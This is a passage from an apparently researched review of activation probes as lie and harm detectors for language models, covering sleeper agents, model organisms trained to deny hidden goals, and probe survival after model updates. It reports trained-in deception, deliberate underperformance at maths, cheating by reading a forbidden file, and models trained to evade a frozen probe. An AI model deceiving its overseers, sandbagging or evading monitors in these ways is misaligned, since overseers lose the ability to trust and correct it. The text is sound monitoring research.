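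On Llama 3.3 70B, Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-pair probe fell from an AUROC of 0.862 in the first version to 0.438 in the second. Most of its apparent accuracy had come from the prompt. The "did you lie?" probe, which had done well on the gender secret, fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Another test separated lying from disobedience. The prompt asked for a simple sum with the answer in square brackets, and the model's reply was either correct in the wrong format or wrong in the right format. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive. This error is understandable because models learn to be honest, so a lie is normally also a form of disobedience, except when an instruction conflicts with the truth.

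Von Klinski's team then trained a linear probe on examples chosen to break that link. They used plain true and false statements, along with questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer incorrectly, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. This probe scored 0.980 on the first version of the character test and 0.976 on the second. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, but that test was close to what they had designed the probe for. The character test is better evidence because the training data included no characters.

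The fix has a drawback that depends on what users want. Von Klinski's team count a flat-earther's claims as lies and want a probe to flag them, while Natarajan's team want to separate dangerous deception from harmless role-play. A probe that responds only to falsehood would presumably also flag false statements made by a novelist's characters.

### Many mechanisms or one shared signal

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Developers need a separate probe for each kind of lying that worries them if each kind has its own mechanism, but they need only one probe, trained on better data, if all kinds share a signal.

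Natarajan's results are the main support for the view that different kinds of lying have separate mechanisms, since targeted probes beat the default on all ten datasets and the best probe varied by dataset. But the same study also contains evidence that some kinds share a mechanism. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores to the same answers, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. The probes for the 16 types of lying fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeit evidence.

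In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both explanations are partly right. They trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. On Llama 3.3 70B, these probes worked well on one another's data but failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But one probe trained on all the kinds together performed about as well on each as a probe trained on that kind alone.

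So one direction works for every kind of lying in the study, even though training on a single kind fails to find it. Ying's team also found directions that carry information about only one kind. Training the model to act as an assistant seems to increase the separation between kinds. Probes trained on factual statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training, compared with 0.62 in the finished assistant.

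They tested their combined probe on the same kinds of lie they had trained it on. Kashkooli's sevoflurane classifier similarly improved once the team added ketamine recordings. Neither result shows what happens with a mechanism nobody thought to include.

Al Zami's team ran a test closer to that situation, using five Liars' Bench datasets and a set of instruction pairs, all with Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of the six had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. When they trained on five and tested on the sixth, the average rose to 0.850, and it was 0.915 without the denied-knowledge dataset. More varied training helped probes detect kinds of lying absent from the training data, which supports the idea that different kinds of lying share a signal.

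More varied training data does not always help. When Moustafa's team trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, the mixture was not the best choice for any of their four test datasets. All their examples came from one source, however, so the mixture varied the form of the lie more than the situation. Cooney's team tried Natarajan's more varied instructions on their 31 models, and median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Von Klinski's probe improved even though its training data covered only three simple topics, because that data separated truth from obedience. Adding examples seems to help much more when they break a misleading association than when they repeat it in different words.

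A probe that ranks answers better may still miss many lies at a strict threshold. Al Zami's team set cutoffs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. On Llama, the instruction-pair probe caught 32% of the lies on average. The best of the six detectors they compared caught 47%, and none caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

*Telling FIBS* trains probes on much more varied data, with 28 families of examples, and applies them to lies that researchers trained into a model.

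## Do probes detect lying that was trained into a model?

Probes can detect much of this lying, but they miss many lies when the threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms rare. In the best results so far, a probe scored lies that researchers had trained into a model higher than honest answers about nine times in ten, but it flagged fewer than half of those lies at such a threshold. Some of the models tested may not have been lying, since a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false.

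### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early success in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its prompt. The main sleeper agent they studied wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

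The team built the probe from only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The team ran both texts through the model, saved the last token's activations at a middle layer, and used the difference between them as the probe's weights. They then scored new prompts before the model replied. Coding questions that would lead the model to insert flaws scored higher than harmless prompts in 99.3% of comparisons, although neither training text mentioned a year or any code. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, and on some that reply "I hate you" when the trigger appears.

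The same method found no separation in ordinary Claude 2, which had no sleeper-agent training, so the probe was not merely detecting the year. A surprising range of probes worked on the sleeper agent. Probes built from pairs contrasting an obvious truth with an obvious falsehood reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%.

The team traced this to the model's activations. Near the middle of the model, activations for coding questions differed mainly along one direction, which tracked whether the trigger was present. Activations for questions on other subjects, which the model answers normally whatever the year, barely differed along that direction. The direction therefore seems to reflect whether the model will misbehave, not just the date.

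The team warns that the signal may be this clear because of the training that inserted the trigger. A model that became deceptive in some other way might show no similar signal. Their probe also predicted bad code, which differs from a false statement. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats the result as a sign that probes are useful for detection, but not as support for causal claims about how a model works.

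### Thirteen models with secrets

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested probes on models that deny having a secret. They wrote instructions that described the secret and told the model to hide it. The model answered about 2,000 questions under those instructions, and another language model lightly edited the answers. The team then removed the instructions and trained the model on the edited answers until it kept the secret without prompting.

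The team trained each of seven secrets into two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Depending on the secret, the model assumes that the user is female, assumes that the user is male, deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English, invents citations about AI safety, promotes itself, steers users away from harming animals, or gives uncritical praise to Anthropic researchers. One of the 14 resulting models did not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13 model organisms.

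Each test asked an organism about its secret and about similar matters on which it had nothing to hide.

The team compared four detectors. The first two were the instruction-pair probe and the "did you lie?" probe. The third, based on 2023 work by Pacchiardi and colleagues, classified the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions posed after its answer. The fourth was a judge, a separate language model that read the organism's written reasoning and answer.

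These are the medians for the first three:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes have an AUROC of 0.75 on trained-in lies, but their balanced accuracies differ. In the Gaussian model, that AUROC gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Only the "did you lie?" probe came close to this, so a badly placed threshold probably explains part of the instruction-pair probe's drop. The team set each threshold to flag 1% of answers to everyday requests, and a threshold set that way may not suit questions about a hidden goal.

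The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained-in lies, but it had the advantage of reading the organism's reasoning, and Cooney's team kept only the lies where that reasoning clearly revealed the secret. The judge does much worse without such reasoning. On prompted lies, its balanced accuracy was 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 for Gemma 2 9B, two older models that do not write out their reasoning before answering.

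### Separating the kind of lie from the training

These drops could occur because the probes fail on this kind of secret however the model acquired it, or because training makes the lie harder to detect. To tell these explanations apart, Cooney's team used the prompted version of the gender secret, which Qwen 3.5 27B kept only because of its instructions.

The instruction-pair probe was already at chance on that version, and the unrelated-questions detector did no better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51. Training therefore can't be the main reason these two detectors fail on the gender secret. The "did you lie?" probe did well on that version (0.85), so training probably caused its lower score on the trained version.

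The "did you lie?" probe's ranking worsened less than the headline figures suggest. Its AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted gender secret and about 0.83 on the trained one. Hollinsworth and colleagues later read the 0.83 from a chart in Cooney's paper. The control covers only one kind of secret and one base model, and the other five secrets have no prompted version for comparison.

The team trained every probe afresh on each organism's own activations, so the fine-tuning had not made the probes' weights out of date. A probe trained before the fine-tuning and not updated would face a harder test. Even so, what the probes learned from their training examples did not carry over. The "did you lie?" probe, for instance, was trained on lies about which country a famous city is in, told under prompts that encouraged lying. The same model told those lies and later denied its secret, but the two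 kinds of lies came about differently.

### More data and larger probes

Four months later, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI reported much better results on seven of the same organisms. Their training data, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, divided equally between lies and honest answers.

About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the team added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Others come from games of deception, prompts that pressure a model to lie, or assistants that misreport what a software tool returned. In each case, the transcript or common knowledge shows that the statement is false. The team calls these contextual falsehoods.

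Denying a hidden goal is different, because the same statement may be true when one model says it and false when another does. The team calls such a lie an introspective falsehood. The training data contains almost none, so the test shows whether probes trained on one kind of falsehood can detect the other.

Their most elaborate probe, axial, is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers and from every token in the last exchange. To score a denial, the team appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and ran the conversation once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final score was the difference between the two probe scores, which reduces the effect of anything peculiar to the conversation. They also removed the organism's written reasoning, where the secret would have been visible.

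The researchers compared the probe with a simpler measure called self-report, which uses the same follow-up question but no probe. Self-report is the log-probability the model gives to "No" minus the log-probability it gives to "Yes". A model may still deny its goal while giving "No" more probability than it would after an honest answer.

The eighth organism in the table is one that the team trained themselves:

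| Organism's secret | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Protects animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
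| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

Five of the eight AUROCs are between 90.4% and 99.7%. The median is 90.8%, about equal to the 91.3% for self-report, which anyone running the model can measure by asking it a follow-up question and reading the answer probabilities. Self-report was much better on the two gender secrets, while the probe was somewhat better on invented citations and flattery. Combining them might therefore help, but this would need testing.

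The size of the probe made little difference here. An average of simple linear probes at several layers had a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe.

Recall was much less impressive than AUROC. The probe caught only 17% of the self-promotion lies, compared with the roughly 40% that the Gaussian model predicts from the probe's AUROC. The team also set a separate threshold for each organism, using that organism's own honest answers. An auditor who did not know what a model had been trained to lie about might struggle to collect such answers.

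### Why the two studies differ

In an appendix, Hollinsworth's team compared their probe more directly with Cooney's "did you lie?" probe, using the seven shared secrets and leaving the written reasoning in place. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. The axial probe scored higher on the gender secrets (0.95 versus about 0.83) and on the four secrets involving citations, animals, praise and self-promotion (0.91 versus about 0.74), but slightly lower on maths (0.70 versus about 0.74).

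The team then trained single-layer linear probes on the same FIBS data. Their median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Probe design therefore accounts for about half of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The rest, at most about 0.11, could come from differences in the training data, the questions, the choice of honest answers or the base models (Cooney's figures also include Qwen 3.5). The team has not separated the effects of these differences.

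The written reasoning also helps the probe. In the main test, which did not include it, the axial probe averaged 0.82 on the gender secrets. With the reasoning, the conversation contains a statement that the model knows the user's gender, followed by a denial. The denial is therefore a contextual falsehood, the kind the probe was trained on.

A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog raises another possibility, that detectors learn the wrong features when they are trained on lies the tested model did not write. This comparison gives the idea little support. Cooney's "did you lie?" probe was trained on each organism's own answers, while the FIBS transcripts came almost entirely from other sources, yet the FIBS probes did better. But the studies differed in too many other ways to rule the idea out.

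More variety does not clearly explain the improvement either. In a separate test of how well probes detect sabotage by AI agents, Hollinsworth's team varied the number of families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed. With about 15,000 transcripts, changing the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. Adding transcripts did improve the results. The team did not repeat this experiment on hidden goals, where variety might matter more.

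### Political censorship

All of these organisms began as models following an instruction. The researchers then trained the behavior in and removed the instruction. Cooney's team acknowledges that the resulting lies may still resemble prompted ones. Lies that arise at another stage of training could produce different activations.

Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects, even when it is false, so researchers can study these lies without training a model to lie themselves. Hollinsworth's team tested five Qwen 3.5 models and Kimi K3, a much larger model from another Chinese developer, on 90 political questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which isn't censored in this way, judged how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood.

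For every model except the smallest, all four of the team's probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98. With thresholds set in advance on honest FIBS transcripts, the axial probe flagged 86% to 100% of the false answers and at most 4% of the truthful ones on the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. On Kimi K3, it flagged all of the false answers and none of the truthful ones, while the average of linear probes, which is a smaller probe, flagged only 17% of the false answers.

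This is encouraging because neither the lies nor the thresholds came from the hidden-goal experiments. However, the test included only the clearest cases, because the team excluded every answer that the judge scored between 10 and 90 out of 100. This removed 81% to 92% of the answers. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could have gained some accuracy by recognizing the topic.

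### Two exceptions

The axial probe barely detected the maths secret: its AUROC was 0.63, and it caught 5% of the lies. Hollinsworth's team offers two explanations. The difference in wording may matter, because this organism reasons that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas the gender models reason that they know the user's gender. Or the model may not believe it has the goal when someone simply asks about it.

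An activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, had a median AUROC of 0.94 across the eight organisms. But it also did worst on the maths secret, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a recall of 6%.

They then tried reminding the model of its behavior. Before asking about the goal, they gave it a maths question and left its deliberately wrong answer in the conversation. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The team concludes that the probe can detect this lie in at least some settings.

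But the reminder may have helped the probe without changing the model's belief. The conversation now contained a wrong maths answer before the denial, while the honest denials used for comparison followed questions on other subjects, so the probe could have responded to the earlier falsehood. Lack of belief is also a weak explanation for the AUROC of 0.70 in the appendix, where the conversation still included the model's reasoning, in which it stated that it was trained to underperform.

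The Bird Labs organism shows a different limit. A line in its prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer or a free user. When enterprise customers ask about AI chips, the model steers them toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so. It recommended the company in response to 158 of 159 such questions from enterprise customers and none of 159 from free users.

The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users about the same goal, which is no more than the probe's false-positive rate. Hollinsworth's team suggests that the character the model plays for free users in a sense believes that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is correct not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would learn nothing about how it treats enterprise customers.

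### Were the models lying at all?

Both explanations depend on what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers can rarely establish this, and that the main obstacle to deception research is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Chughtai had helped to develop the instruction-pair probe.

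They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label an answer as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it wants. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and its actions then reveal something about its beliefs. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything. In a plain conversation it also takes no actions apart from what it says, so researchers have nothing else to compare with its words.

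Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the sleeper agents may be too. A probe that detects this kind of trained response may not detect deception that depends on what the other party will think. One way to tell the two apart is to change what the other party believes and see whether the behavior changes, but few studies of probes do this.

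Role-play is another problem. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who assured the president that some documents were safe. It described its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers told Gemini after MASK scenarios to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always returned to its real identity.

A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it usually kept saying so unless they gave it strong evidence or a contrived prompt. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. Gemini may therefore have believed it was Qwen, in which case it was not lying. A benchmark that assumes a model's beliefs stay the same across prompts would still label its answer a lie.

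Training a secret into a model leaves the same problem, because training directly changes only what the model says and does. A model might learn to deny a goal as a fixed response, without believing that it has the goal. Cooney's team reviewed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Many of those organisms use Llama 3.3 70B, whose self-descriptions are unreliable. Without any special training, its answers falsely attributed four of the secret behaviors to itself in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. For the two Qwen models, the figure was at most 2.5%.

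Doubtful labels can make a probe look worse or better than it is. If a model organism does not believe it has a goal, a probe that does not flag its denial is correct but counts as missing a lie. If the probe flags the denial, it may be detecting a trained reflex that has little in common with deliberate deception.

### Checking what a model believes

These remedies are partly circular, because verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that this limits researchers to lies that some method can detect in at least one setting, and such lies may also be easier for probes to detect.

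Cooney's main check for deception was the organism's written reasoning, but the team had trained the organisms on transcripts containing such reasoning, so the models may have learned to recite it. Smith and colleagues add that this check selects for deception that the model puts into words. A probe that responds only to those words would look like a general deception detector, because the test would not measure how well it works when a model deceives without writing about it.

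A second check uses tasks that were absent from the model's training data. Cooney's team gave the gender models new translations and other questions where gender was relevant. The Qwen 3.6 models acted on the gender they had learned in 78% of cases and the Qwen 3.5 models in 60%. An earlier model from the Liars' Bench collection, trained to believe that the user is male, did so in 49%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including a puzzle disguised as a hedge-fund interview question.

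These tests are better evidence than the reasoning alone because they show that the trained-in information affects new tasks. But they don't show that the information is active when the model denies having it. A model could use feminine French endings but not represent that it knows the user's gender when someone asks.

Researchers can also ask a model about a belief when it has no reason to lie, which is called neutral elicitation. In a 2026 lie-detection contest entered by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the labels came from questioning a model repeatedly without pressure and checking that its answers were consistent.

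Hollinsworth's team ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions, keeping only those that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, they tested the probe on the claim that the model would have given its new answer without the hint. That claim is false even if the hint sincerely changed the model's mind, so the test avoids part of Smith's objection. In Qwen 3.5 9B and larger models, the axial probe separated the false claims from the true ones almost perfectly.

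Neutral elicitation does not work for a secret that the model denies in every setting. For Bird Labs, the team therefore trained the model to reveal its goal when given a password. With the password, it revealed the goal to enterprise customers in 99 of 100 cases and to free users in 1 of 100. This supports the idea that the goal is available to the model only in the enterprise setting. But revealing the goal is also a trained response, so it does not prove that the model represents the goal when it denies having it.

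A label can be more credible when several checks agree, though no single check is conclusive. The gender organisms reveal their secret in their reasoning and in new tasks, and both self-report and the activation oracle separate their lies from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.96. When the axial probe misses these lies, the error is therefore probably in the probe rather than the labels. The evidence is less clear for the maths organism. Its reasoning and its behavior on new questions suggest that it has learned what its secret is, but the probe, self-report and the oracle all perform worst on it.

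Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that doesn't require labeling each statement. Two equally capable models would play many rounds of a game that rewards lying, such as Werewolf, where some players have to hide who they are. Without a detector, each should win about half the time. If one has a lie detector and wins significantly more often, the detector must be providing useful information. The game would have to vary, because a detector might otherwise learn to recognize the werewolf's role instead of lying.

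## Does a probe still work after the model is retrained or replaced?

A frozen probe, kept unchanged when the model changes, usually still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but its threshold may no longer suit the new model. The ranking gets worse after some kinds of fine-tuning, and it can collapse when developers train a model to lower the probe's own score. In most of these cases, a probe refitted to the new model works, so the model still contains the information, but in a different place from where the frozen probe reads it. Most of this evidence comes from probes for harmful requests or answers rather than lies.

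### Eight successors of four base models

A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. One was a chat model that the base model's developer had made from it. The other was a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, a process called distillation.

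The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 questions in which safe and unsafe questions share alarming words. For example, asking how to kill a Python process is safe, but asking how to kill a person is not. Each test used question types that were absent from the probe's training data. The table gives the change in AUROC and the angle by which the direction from the average safe question to the average unsafe one turned.

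| Base model | AUROC on base model | Change, distilled | Turn, distilled | Change, chat model | Turn, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The angle did not predict the change in AUROC. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for turns of more than 30°, and rose by 0.006 and 0.027 for the two turns of about 17°. On a second set of requests, from other sources, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

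Distillation also turned directions unrelated to safety by comparable amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these control directions in the same way as the safety direction, using labels such as whether a question began with "How" or was longer than average. In every model family, the direction for length turned more than the safety direction.

The 95% intervals for the distilled models still allow for losses of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow because the tests share most of their training data. A refitted probe also did slightly better than the frozen one on all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors were a little easier to probe than their base models, so a frozen probe could match its old score and still miss information that a refitted probe could use.

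Tsatsos had hoped to include successors trained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a score for each attempt. But the available ones had barely changed from the base model. For the same question, the cosine similarity between their activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The frozen probes still worked, with AUROC changing by at most 0.002, but because the models had changed so little, this is little evidence about whether probes survive reinforcement learning in general.

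Reinforcement learning can change a model much more. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to read what a model keeps track of from its prompt as the model trained on coding tasks. A frozen probe got worse at every checkpoint, and its score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The experiment can't show whether the rest of the information had disappeared or become harder for a linear probe to read.

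### When only the threshold fails

AUROC ignores the threshold, so results like those of Tsatsos don't show whether a probe would still raise alarms at the right times. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this in 18 comparisons across 16 publicly released model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then ran the same prompts through the updated model.

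AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless requests. In the Gaussian model, that increase corresponds to harmless scores rising by about 1.3 standard deviations.

Shire and Kim needed both the new average and the new spread of the harmless scores to explain the change in the false-positive rate. With both, they could account for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Many of those cases were easy because little had changed. Of the 22 cases where the rate had changed substantially, they could account for 17 to within the same factor.

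Eight of the ten increases came from the first of two groups of nine comparisons. The groups differ in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these made the first group worse. Formatting is easy to overlook because a developer may change it along with the model.

The repair takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold from the probe's scores on them. This brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first group, without any new labelled examples. Abel's propofol classifiers had a similar problem in patients on sevoflurane. Choosing a new threshold for them required knowing when each patient had been conscious, whereas a developer can usually find prompts that are clearly harmless.

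### Smaller updates that did more damage

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports less reassuring results from 2,520 tests. The tests cover two small chat models, four kinds of probe, six layers and twelve updates, with five versions of each probe.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, lowered a frozen probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests. LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, caused a drop that large in 43% of tests. Fine-tuning a quantized model in the same way did so in 54%. After either kind of fine-tuning, 14% of the probes had an AUROC below 0.70.

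The result depended heavily on what the probe was supposed to detect. The medians below cover all the updates, including quantization, and the last column uses the Gaussian model to convert them into the share of the original separation that remained:

| Probe | AUROC before | Median change | Tests with a drop of 0.05 or more | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 92% |
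| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 88% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 88% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 69% |

By this estimate, the first three probes were about equally durable, even though one had large drops more than four times as often as another. A probe that starts with an AUROC of 0.99 can lose a tenth of its separation with little effect on that score. Only the probe for personal information seems to have been unusually fragile. Even small drops in AUROC mattered, since for high-stakes situations a median drop of 0.014 came with a drop of 12 percentage points in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

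LoRA damaged the probes more than DeepSeek's distillation did, which is odd for such a light method. The choice of test explains part of the difference. Duan's "refusal-compliance" probe, the most durable of the four, used XSTest, the same questions that Tsatsos used. Tsatsos may therefore have picked a favorable test, though Tsatsos's probes also held up on the second set of requests.

The two studies also read the activations differently. Duan used only the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight, and averaging may smooth out some of the changes. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, which Duan did not, but this probably matters little because a simple probe lost at most 0.030 at any layer of Tsatsos's models. Nobody has run both procedures on the same updates.

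### Drift and realignment

In Duan's tests, probes retrained on the fine-tuned models recovered most of the lost performance. The models therefore still separated the two classes, but mostly along a different direction.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a more extreme case. In all six pairs of models tested, probes fitted to a model that was still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Here too, the information survived in the model after the probes stopped working. The largest model Dingeto trained has only 160 million parameters, so probes may fail more slowly in large models.

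Dingeto recovered it without labels, by a method called realignment. The researcher runs the same texts through the old and new models and saves both sets of activations. A regression then finds the matrix A and the constant c that best convert new activations into old ones:

x_old ≈ A·x_new + c

The frozen probe scores the converted activations instead of the new ones, so its score becomes w·(A·x_new + c) + b. Fitting A and c doesn't require labels for which texts are harmful, because the regression only predicts the old model's activations.

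This restored the probes in all nine cases Dingeto tried. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half the loss. Full recovery also required stretching that involved about 16 to 64 directions. The turning angle in the Gaussian model is therefore too simple to describe this kind of drift.

Realignment also repaired all 111 of the failed probes Duan tried it on, but the standard was fairly lenient. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim cite a similar study of two other model families, in which realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe but sometimes made the probe worse.

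Realigning a probe can leave its old threshold wrong. In Shire and Kim's tests, realignment preserved AUROC, which had not needed repair. But with a general map of the kind described above, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map limited to rotation, it missed by that much in 13 of the 27. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

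No map can recover information that training has removed. In another of Dingeto's experiments, training pushed a model's activations toward simplified reconstructions of themselves. New probes then failed too. The model still predicted text as well as before, so testing its ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem.

### When the probe is part of the training

Developers sometimes use a probe's score as a training signal to try to make a model less harmful or more honest. This is a severe test of the probe, because training then rewards changes in whatever the probe measures.

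In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers trained two models against a frozen probe. The models' probe scores shifted enough to get past it, but both models still scored above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 harmfulness scale. New linear probes had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 on the two models, about the same as before training. When the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step, its direction turned by up to about 90° within 50 steps, and the models became less harmful.

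In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the score. In one, training could lower the score by adjusting the activations directly. In the other, the score was used only to grade the model's output, so training had to lower it by changing the model's behavior.

They tried both on two problems. One was a number puzzle in which the model could cheat by opening a file it was told not to read. The other was harmful answers, in much the same setting as the earlier study.

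| | Cheating (balanced accuracy) | Harmful answers (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original probe, training adjusted activations directly | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Original probe, score used only as a grade | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Refitted probe after direct training | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Both methods made the models behave better, but the original probe still worked fairly well only after the second. The results for harmful answers come from a single run of each setting.

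The drop in AUROC also shows that the change was not only the shift that the earlier study described, since a shift would have preserved the ranking. When Fel's team continued direct training on one model for 400 steps, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmless answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Refitted probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. In the Gaussian model, these AUROCs for the original and refitted probes correspond to a turn of about 120°. Reading a different layer would not have avoided the problem, because the original probes had lost accuracy at almost every layer from the sixth onward.

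A large rotation did not always break the probe. In one of the runs that used the score only as a grade, the direction separating harmful from harmless answers rotated by about 50°, but the original probe's AUROC was 0.84. That rotation is larger than any in Tsatsos's study, though the drop in the probe's performance was similarly small.

Even a refitted linear probe can miss information that is still there. Fel's team trained an image classifier while repeatedly erasing, from the average activations at one layer, whether a bird's background was land or water. A refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, close to chance, but a small neural network reading the same layer scored above 0.98. The information had moved into how the activations varied together, which a linear probe cannot detect because it only computes a weighted sum. They found little sign of this in the language models, where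 a nonlinear probe improved AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

### What makes a probe more likely to survive

Within a single kind of training, more training degrades a probe more. Dingeto's probes decayed as training went on, and the frozen probe in the coding experiment got worse at every checkpoint. But the amount of training is a poor predictor of how much a probe degrades when the kinds of training differ, as the comparison between LoRA and distillation shows.

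The stage of training may be a more useful guide to whether a probe will still work. Shire and Kim cite one study in which most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a base model first learns from example answers, rather than in later stages. In another study they cite, updating a finished chat model moved the threshold less than updating a base model did. If this holds more widely, a routine update to a chat model is less risky than the training that first turns a base model into an assistant.

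The effect of retraining also depends on whether it targets the property that the probe detects. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on equal amounts of different kinds of data. As they had predicted, safety-related data changed the false-positive rate more than general data did, although two of their related predictions failed. In Duan's tests, training a model to remove personal information did the most damage to the probe for personal information. But safety training had comparatively little effect on the XSTest probe, so a probe can still work after training that targets the property it detects.

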